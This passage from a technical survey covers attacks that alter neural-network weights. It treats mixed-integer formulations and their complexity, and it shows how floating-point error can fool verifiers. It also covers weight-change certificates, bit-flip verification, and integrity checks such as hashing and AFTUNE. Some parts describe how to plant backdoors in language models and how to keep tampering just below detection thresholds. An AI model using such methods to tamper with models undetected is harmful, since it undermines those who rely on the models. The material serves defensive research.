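Products of unknowns weaken the relaxation further. If two unknowns each lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear constraints on their product allow any value from 0 to 0.5 when both unknowns are 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter of its size but replaces one problem with four smaller ones. An attack on two layers can contain such a product for every combination of a sample and a changed weight in the second layer.

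### Fixing ReLUs with tight limits

A ReLU needs no 0-1 variable if the limits on $\delta$ are too tight for it to switch on or off, so lowering the limits shrinks the program. Suppose the program covers one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs and 100 samples, with the ReLUs' original inputs $v$ spread evenly between −5 and 5. If the previous layer's outputs add up to 20 for every sample, a limit of $r$ on the change to each weight and bias lets $v$ move by at most $21r$.

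| Largest change per parameter | ReLUs can switch if $v$ is within | 0-1 variables left out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 of zero | 210 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 of zero | 1,050 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 of zero | 2,100 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 of zero | 5,000 |

An attacker can start with a small limit on how much each parameter in a layer can change, then widen the limit after each failure. If the solver proves no solution exists at 0.05, every attack on that layer must change some parameter by more than 0.05. If the limits determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive, the problem is a linear program.

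Bounds can also come from slower calculations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues tightens its bounds in three stages. It starts with interval arithmetic, then solves a relaxed linear program for each variable, and finally runs the full mixed-integer program for each variable, stopping early.

An attack the solver has already found also limits how far a ReLU's input can move. If that attack has ℓ1 size $D$, any smaller attack moves the input by less than $D$ times the layer's largest input, or by less than $D$ if the largest input is below 1. With $D = 1.5$ and a largest input of 2, the movement is less than 3, so the solver can fix every ReLU whose input is at least 3 from zero. Finding a small attack early can therefore speed up the proof that no smaller one exists.

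### Uncertain parameters in the worst case

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Mixed-integer linear programs are in NP, but solving them can take exponential time in the worst case.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) studies WFAULT, its name for the problem of deciding whether a network gives an unsafe output for some choice of parameters and some permitted input. Each parameter may take any value in its own interval, and linear constraints define the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs.

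The paper proves that WFAULT is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), which makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. Solutions may involve irrational numbers, so there may be no short exact answer to check.

The proof turns multiplication inside the network into equations. An input of 1 that passes through connections with weights $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ becomes $\theta_1\theta_2$. The definition of an unsafe output can require this product to equal 1, and it can also require sums such as $\theta_1 + \theta_3 = \theta_4$. These two kinds of equation are enough to express any polynomial system.

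WFAULT remains ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit outputs its input unchanged instead of applying a ReLU, and even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. Tight limits can fix the ReLU states, but they don't remove the products. According to the paper, no mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can express WFAULT unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The theorem doesn't cover the search for weights that give a finite list of samples chosen labels. WFAULT asks about one input, not a list, and three features of the hardness proof are missing from the attack:

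- It requires exact equations between outputs, whereas the attack only requires one logit to be higher than the others.
- It uses some parameters in two places. Convolutional layers do reuse their weights, but the complexity is unknown when each parameter appears only once.
- It multiplies uncertain parameters from successive layers. An attack on one layer has no such products.

With a finite list of samples and a limit on each weight change, the attack problem can be written as a mixed-integer program, so it is no harder than mixed-integer programming in general.

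| What the attacker changes | Difficulty at most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, targeted | Polynomial time | Linear program |
| One hidden layer | NP | Once the ReLU states are known, a linear program remains |
| Several layers, real-valued weights | ∃ℝ | System of polynomial constraints |
| Any layers, weights stored as bits | NP | Anyone can check the bits by running the network |

Results on training are closer to the multi-layer attack because they also concern finite lists of samples. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, prove that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some weights bring the total error on given training data below a threshold. They suggest this explains why integer-programming solvers seem to be of little use for training. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends the result to two-layer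 fully connected networks. According to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem remains this hard with only two inputs, two outputs and ReLU activations.

Training still differs from the attack, because its weights start out free and its goal is a small total error. An attacker starts from a trained network, wants to change a few labels and often limits each parameter. Neither line of work establishes how hard the attacker's problem is.

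Worst-case results also don't show that ordinary trained networks are hard. For the verification of inputs, though, a little noise in the parameters doesn't remove the hard cases. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias of specially constructed networks with one hidden layer. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average for all of these networks. The gap between safe and unsafe networks grows with their size, so the noise rarely changes the right answer. The verifier is given the noisy parameters, so the result doesn't apply directly to an attacker who chooses them, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

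### A program that includes training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, indicates how large a problem current solvers can handle when it contains many products of unknowns. Its program reproduces all of training, and each step multiplies weights that are already unknown, so the constraints are quadratic. The researchers used Gurobi 13.0 with eight threads and a one-hour limit.

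| Dataset | Features | Training samples | Test samples | Attack | Proven optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 80 | 20 | Replace up to 8 samples | Yes |
| Diabetes | 10 | 320 | 89 | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 | Yes |
| Halfmoons | 9 | 100 | 40 | Flip labels | Only up to 5 flips |

Every model was a single linear layer. Training on Iris took four passes through the data in batches of 20, so the program contained 16 successive updates.

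The Halfmoons result is only slightly beyond exhaustive search. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 of 100 labels, 75 million ways to choose 5 and 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. The researchers' local search, which retrains the small model for many choices at once, could try every combination of up to about four flips.

For six or more flips, the solver ran out of time but still gave a valid limit on the damage. Earlier methods that only compute bounds gave a trivial lower bound of 0% accuracy in all these tests. The researchers attribute this to using smaller datasets than the earlier work did.

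The researchers also needed big-M constants for the predictions. Finding tight constants for every test sample would have required solving two hard programs per sample. Instead, they solved two programs for the smallest and largest logit of one artificial input that could lie anywhere in the hull of the test samples. The resulting bounds hold for all the test samples. On Iris, the tighter bounds raised the solver's guarantee faster but hardly helped it find better attacks. Adding the local search produced strong attacks quickly and greatly shortened the time to a proof.

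A direct attack on the weights of such a model would be far easier to compute, because it has no training steps to reproduce and its constraints are linear. For Iris, an attack that specifies the labels of all 20 test samples has five unknown parameters and 20 constraints, which a solver handles almost instantly. The one-hour timeouts therefore don't indicate a size limit for weight attacks on one layer. They are more relevant to attacks on several layers, whose constraints also contain products of unknowns, but these attacks don't have a long chain of training steps.

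### Numerical error

Solvers accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver treats a 0-1 variable $a$ as zero if it is no larger than 0.00001, and the big-M constant $U$ is 100,000. The constraint $y \le Ua$ then allows a ReLU to output as much as 1 when it should output 0. With $U = 3$, the error is at most 0.00003, which is another reason to compute tight bounds.

The deployed network also rounds its numbers, and not always in the same way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested how this affects the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, then searched nearby for an altered image that the real network misclassified. They used 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network, and disproved the verifier's claim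 in 82 of 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those 82 cases.

In the examples shown, the wrong class led by between 0.0000001 and 0.0007. These are deliberately chosen borderline cases, but a solver that minimises a weight change also stops at the boundary of its constraints. A margin of 0.01 would have exceeded every error in those examples.

Specially built networks can produce much larger errors. In double precision, adding 1 to $2^{54}$ and then subtracting $2^{54}$ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Zombori and colleagues used this effect as a hidden switch. The network's label could actually change, but the verifier reported this as impossible with all three solvers they tried. They could also spread the huge weight this required over 20 or 50 layers, so that no single weight looked extreme.

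Exact arithmetic in the solver wouldn't fix this problem, because the deployed network still rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the calculations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this dependence.

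An attacker can deal with these errors by requiring a safety margin $\gamma$ and then testing the altered network on every listed sample, using the real system's number format and hardware. If a label is wrong, the attacker increases $\gamma$ and solves again. If the order of addition varies, it makes sense to repeat the test.

A defender can't check a proof of impossibility in this way, because there are infinitely many weight changes to try. The defender should instead make the attack easier in the program, for example by counting it as successful if the wrong class comes within $\gamma$ of the highest logit. If the easier program also has no solution, errors smaller than $\gamma$ can't make a real attack possible. Some solvers produce exact or conservative answers, but in 2021 Jia and Rinard described their performance as limited and knew of none that had been used on neural networks.

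### Exact solving compared with gradient and splitting methods

Gradient methods handle the largest networks. Tong and colleagues used them to find inputs that maximise the output of networks with up to eight hidden layers of 10,000 ReLUs each. An exact program for the largest of these could need 80,000 binary variables for a single input. Each gradient step requires only a few passes through the network, and the runs lasted two hours on one processor core. The networks had random weights, and the method doesn't prove that no better input exists.

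They compared this with a method that solves a linear program for the region where no ReLU switches, moves just past its edge and repeats. That method did best on the smallest networks and improved with more running time, but the gradient methods did better on larger networks. An attack that changes one hidden layer's weights could use either approach, because the logits also change linearly with those weights until a ReLU switches.

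Splitting methods such as ADMM can handle discrete choices that are difficult for gradient methods, but neither proves a lower bound. The table compares the approaches using examples from attacks, repair and training, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Method | What failure proves | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, output layer | No attack within the limits | Goebbels: 60,000 images, 8 features | About 17 min, including training of other layers |
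| Mixed-integer program, hidden layer | No attack within the limits, if the solver finishes | Majd and colleagues: 500 samples, 20 ReLUs | Not reported |
| ADMM, bits of the output layer | Nothing | Bai and colleagues: one ImageNet image per attack | 223 s |
| Gradient descent attack | Nothing | The same ImageNet task | 62 s |

An attacker can also find an attack with gradients or ADMM and give it to the solver as a starting point. The solver can then discard every branch that can't improve on that attack.

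## Guarantees against weight changes and ways to detect them

A certificate against weight changes gives a radius around the trained parameters within which no change can alter a given sample's predicted label. This radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the label, and any successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, if a certificate covers every change below 0.375 and an attack of size 0.5 works, the smallest such change is between 0.375 and 0.5. Finding a smaller attack or proving a larger radius would narrow this range.

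An exact solver computes both numbers but may not finish on a large network. The faster methods below return a radius that may be smaller than the true one.

### A certificate from intervals

A small network without biases has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad z_A = h_1, \qquad z_B = h_2.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the values entering the ReLUs are 3 and −1, so the logits are 3 and 0 and the network predicts A. The attacker may change each of the eight weights (four in each layer, two of them zero) by at most $r$. Interval arithmetic, with the weights varying instead of the pixels, gives the range of every value:

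1. Both inputs are 1, so the value entering each ReLU moves by at most $2r$. The first lies between $3 - 2r$ and $3 + 2r$, and the second between $-1 - 2r$ and $-1 + 2r$.
2. If $r$ is at most 0.5, the second value never rises above zero. Then $h_2 = 0$, and $h_1$ lies between $3 - 2r$ and $3 + 2r$.
3. A's weight on $h_1$ can fall from 1 to $1 - r$, so A's logit is at least $(1 - r)(3 - 2r)$. B's weight on $h_1$ can rise from 0 to $r$, so B's logit is at most $r(3 + 2r)$.
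4. Subtracting the two gives a margin of at least $3 - 8r$.

The margin stays positive if $r$ is below 0.375, so no such change alters the label, however many of the eight weights it touches.

Attacks give an upper limit on the smallest harmful change. An attacker who changes only the hidden layer has to move its weights by 1, which brings both logits to 1. Changing only the output layer takes 0.5, because the two weights on $h_1$ then both equal 0.5. The smallest harmful change is therefore between 0.375 and 0.5.

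The gap comes from the calculation, not the network, because step 3 uses the smallest possible $h_1$ for A and the largest for B, although both logits depend on the same $h_1$. Bounding the margin directly avoids this. The margin is $h_1$ times the difference between the two weights. That difference is at least $1 - 2r$, so the margin is at least $(1 - 2r)(3 - 2r)$. This is positive for every $r$ below 0.5, so the certified radius now matches the attack's.

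| Limit per weight | Lowest logit of A | Highest logit of B | Smallest margin by intervals | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.52 | −0.20 | 0.44 |

### Formulas for one layer

Weng and colleagues published an early certificate for weight changes in 2020. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an optimisation problem that allows every weight in a layer to change by the same amount and covers one input at a time. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reports that accounting for sensitivity to weight changes during training helped networks keep their accuracy after quantisation, but that the certificate needs an extra optimisation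 routine.

Tsai and colleagues replaced the routine with a formula. If only hidden layer $N$ changes, and each of its weights moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin between classes $i$ and $j$ falls by at most

$$\varepsilon \; \|h^{(N-1)}\|_1 \; R_{N+1} \cdots R_{K-1} \; \|w_i - w_j\|_1,$$

where $R_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit of layer $k$. The first two factors limit how far a unit in the changed layer can move. Each later layer can magnify that movement by at most $R_k$, and the last factor converts it into a change in the margin. Dividing the sample's margin by everything except $\varepsilon$ gives the certified radius.

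For the output layer, the limit is $2\varepsilon\|h\|_1$. This gives a guaranteed radius equal to the size of the smallest ℓ∞ attack on one sample, so there is no gap between the guarantee and the attack for that layer.

For a hidden layer, the formula can give too small a radius. In the example, it gives a loss of at most $4\varepsilon$ and a radius of 0.75, while the smallest attack on that layer has size 1. The formula counts all the movement of the second ReLU, although its input has to rise by 1 before the ReLU has any effect. Intervals account for this and give a radius of exactly 1. The product also grows quickly with depth. If four later layers each have $R_k = 5$, together they shrink the radius by a factor of 625.

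Tsai and colleagues extended the analysis to changes in several layers and used their bounds to design a training loss that makes networks more robust to weight changes.

### How tight the deep-network bound is

Theorem 4.1 of *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, applied earlier to the output layer, also covers changes to any number of layers. When changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm, its certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, where $L$ is the same bound as before on how much the logits can move.

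One test of the theorem closely resembles the attack on chosen training samples. The researchers trained a ten-layer linear network on 1,000 points in four classes. They then changed the label of one training point and retrained the network with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. When only one layer could change, the change was never smaller than the theorem's limit, and the two varied similarly from layer to layer. In theory the limit can become exponentially loose with depth, but in this test it was much tighter than that. Letting more layers change reduced the total change needed, so a certificate for one layer does not cover an attack on several.

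A second test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a hidden backdoor that pruning (setting some weights to zero) would activate. The table gives results for one image, which had a margin of 2.55 before pruning.

| Weights pruned | ℓ2 size of the change | Largest margin loss the theorem allows | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
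| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

With $L$ at about 564, the certified radius is 0.0032. The pruning change that flipped the label was about 29 times as large. Pruning doesn't search for the smallest harmful change, so a deliberate attack might have flipped the label with a much smaller one.

The radius is also not a strict guarantee, because the researchers estimated $L$ from the slope of the logits at the current weights, and the slope could be steeper elsewhere within the radius.

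For the language model Phi-2, they compared two estimates of how far its weight matrices could be compressed without changing the outputs on some validation samples. The theorem allowed compression from rank 2,560 to about 2,100, and a linear approximation of the exact one-layer formula allowed compression to about rank 1,900. The estimates are fairly close, but neither is a certificate for this model.

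### Verifying a network against bit flips

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier for networks with quantised weights. It checks whether an attacker who flips up to a set number of bits in any one weight or bias can change the network's predicted label. It can check a single image or every image within a small distance of it.

Testing each altered network separately is slow because a network with 8,000 8-bit parameters has 64,000 possible single flips and 1.3 million ways to flip up to four bits in one parameter. BFAVerifier therefore starts by testing many flips at once. For each parameter, it finds ranges that contain all the values the flips could produce. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111, can become 7, −2, −3 or −5 after one flip. BFAVerifier treats positive and negative values separately, so it checks the range from −5 to −2 and the single value 7.

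The method then propagates each range through the network. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the units before it, as well as by a lowest and highest number. The linear bounds preserve some dependencies that plain intervals lose, such as two logits sharing a hidden value. If the bounds guarantee that the correct class always has the highest logit, every flip in the range is harmless. Otherwise, the method halves the range and tries again.

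A MILP handles the parameters that this step can't prove safe. For each parameter, it has a 0-1 variable for every value that flips could produce, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. Other 0-1 variables encode the ReLUs and which wrong class wins. Multiplying a changed weight by an unknown unit value isn't linear, but the product can be rewritten exactly in linear form because it reduces to 0-1 variables multiplied by bounded numbers. The solver either finds a working attack or proves that no permitted flip changes the label.

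When the attacker changes one parameter, the first step takes polynomial time, but the exact problem is still NP-complete. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, BFAVerifier uses only the first step, so it can prove safety but can't decide the cases where that step finds no proof.

The table combines the results of both steps. The first row covers 8-bit networks, unaltered images and one flip. The other rows cover up to four flips, and most of their tasks involve a range of inputs. ACAS Xu is the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the repair experiments, but the networks used here were retrained.

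| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 5 hidden layers of 10 to 50 units | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 hidden layers of 50 units | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The results most relevant to protecting individual training images are those for unaltered images on the two networks with 100 units per layer, which have about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. BFAVerifier proved 239 of these 240 tasks safe and found an attack for the other. Its first step took about 12 minutes per task on a graphics processor.

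A tiny share of vulnerable parameters was enough for an attack in the small networks. In the 8-bit network with five hidden layers of 50 units, the first step proved 99.9% of parameters safe, but a single flip could still change the label of each of the 20 images tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the first step on networks with up to 6 million parameters. They checked only a random sample of the parameters, so these runs don't certify any whole network. For all the 8-bit networks in this experiment combined, the method took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for testing each flip separately.

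The main limit of these guarantees is that they hold only if the attacker changes a single parameter. They don't cover pairs of bit flips in different parameters, and even the 8,000-parameter network has about 2 billion such pairs. The attacks by Bai and colleagues flipped five or more bits on average and were not restricted to one parameter.

BFAVerifier doesn't require the attacker to preserve other labels, so an attack it finds may make many other predictions wrong and be easy to notice.

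### Hashes of the stored weights

BFAVerifier also lists the parameters it couldn't prove safe, and Zhang and colleagues suggest guarding only those. Guarding every parameter is often practical too. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. A defender who recorded the hash of the clean weights can therefore detect any later change, even one that affects no prediction.

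A hash check won't detect altered weights if an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash, or if the publisher altered the weights before computing the hash. Hashing the file when the system loads it also doesn't detect bits that row hammer later flips in memory, so the defender has to hash the weights in memory repeatedly.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a cloud provider fine-tunes a model and the client never sees the weights. Its system, AFTUNE, requires the provider to publish the base model's hash before it agrees to work for any particular client, so the provider can't tailor a hidden change in the base model to that client. But fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights, so no trusted hash of the final model exists in advance.

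### Checks that tolerate rounding

AFTUNE fills this gap by repeating parts of the training. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps, and commits to hashes of the values at the boundaries of each block. The client later chooses some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (a protected area of the provider's hardware) recomputes them and compares the results with the recorded values.

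Because of rounding, the recomputed weights rarely match the recorded ones exactly. AFTUNE accepts them if the ℓ2 norm of the difference, relative to the norm of the recorded values, is below a threshold. An attack that keeps the relative change in the weights below this threshold would pass.

A detector that flags only large weight changes could miss an attack on one sample. Suppose an output layer has 10,000 weights with a typical size of 0.1, so its ℓ2 norm is about 10. By the closed form for one sample, misclassifying a sample with a margin of 2 and a feature vector of length 20 requires a change of $2/(\sqrt{2} \times 20) \approx 0.07$, or 0.7% of the layer's norm. A detection threshold of 1% would miss this change, while a threshold of 0.1% would catch it.

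Jin and colleagues compared the rounding errors from recomputing a model's weights with the weight changes made by successful attacks. They tested two language models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large, all in BF16 format. The attacks either planted a backdoor or forced a wrong output on a specific sample. The attacker could change every parameter and used gradient descent to search for a change with a small ℓ2 norm. In all four models, the successful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

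This is good evidence that the attacks Jin and colleagues found would stand out, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack would. They call the sizes of the weight changes a lower bound because they attacked one sample at a time, and attacking more would require larger changes. But gradient descent can miss smaller changes, so for a single sample the sizes are upper bounds on the smallest change that works.

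The comparison also treats the attack as one change, but a provider could add a change just below the threshold in each of many blocks. AFTUNE starts each check from the previous block's recorded weights, so every block would pass, and the small changes could add up.

For intermediate values, the same researchers did find attacks that fit within the tolerated error. In BF16, changing the values passed between layers by about as much as the normal rounding error could alter a prediction. Switching to 32-bit numbers reduced the rounding error by three to four orders of magnitude, to well below the size of the smallest attack they found.

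Sampling adds another risk, because a client that checks a random fraction $\pi$ of the blocks detects tampering in $k$ of them with probability of about $1 - (1 - \pi)^k$. An attack on the output layer at one training step affects a single block, so checking half the blocks catches it only half the time. If the client misses that block, it accepts the altered weights as the starting point for later checks.

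### Test accuracy and known training samples

Test accuracy is a weak detector because the chosen training samples aren't in the test set, so it can only reveal an attack's side effects. Those side effects would expose the fault sneaking attack on MNIST, but the bit-flip attack on the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.09 points. Measured accuracy near 70% typically varies by about 0.2 points between random test sets of 50,000 images.

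A defender who reuses the same test images can compare predictions one by one, which is more sensitive than comparing overall accuracy. An attacker who knows those images can add them to the preserved samples. If the mixed-integer program still has a solution, test accuracy doesn't change.

The attack has to change the network's predictions on the chosen samples. A defender who stored the clean network's predictions for the whole training set can therefore run the deployed network on it again and look for differences. For MNIST, this takes 60,000 ordinary predictions. The defender should compare against the stored predictions rather than the correct labels, because the clean network may already misclassify some samples.

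Checking only part of the training set is much less effective than checking all of it. If the attack changed three labels out of 60,000, a random check of 6,000 images has a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing logits as well as labels helps, because a weight change usually shifts the logits of many samples whose labels stay the same. Comparing logits requires a tolerance for rounding, but comparing labels doesn't when the sample's original margin was large.
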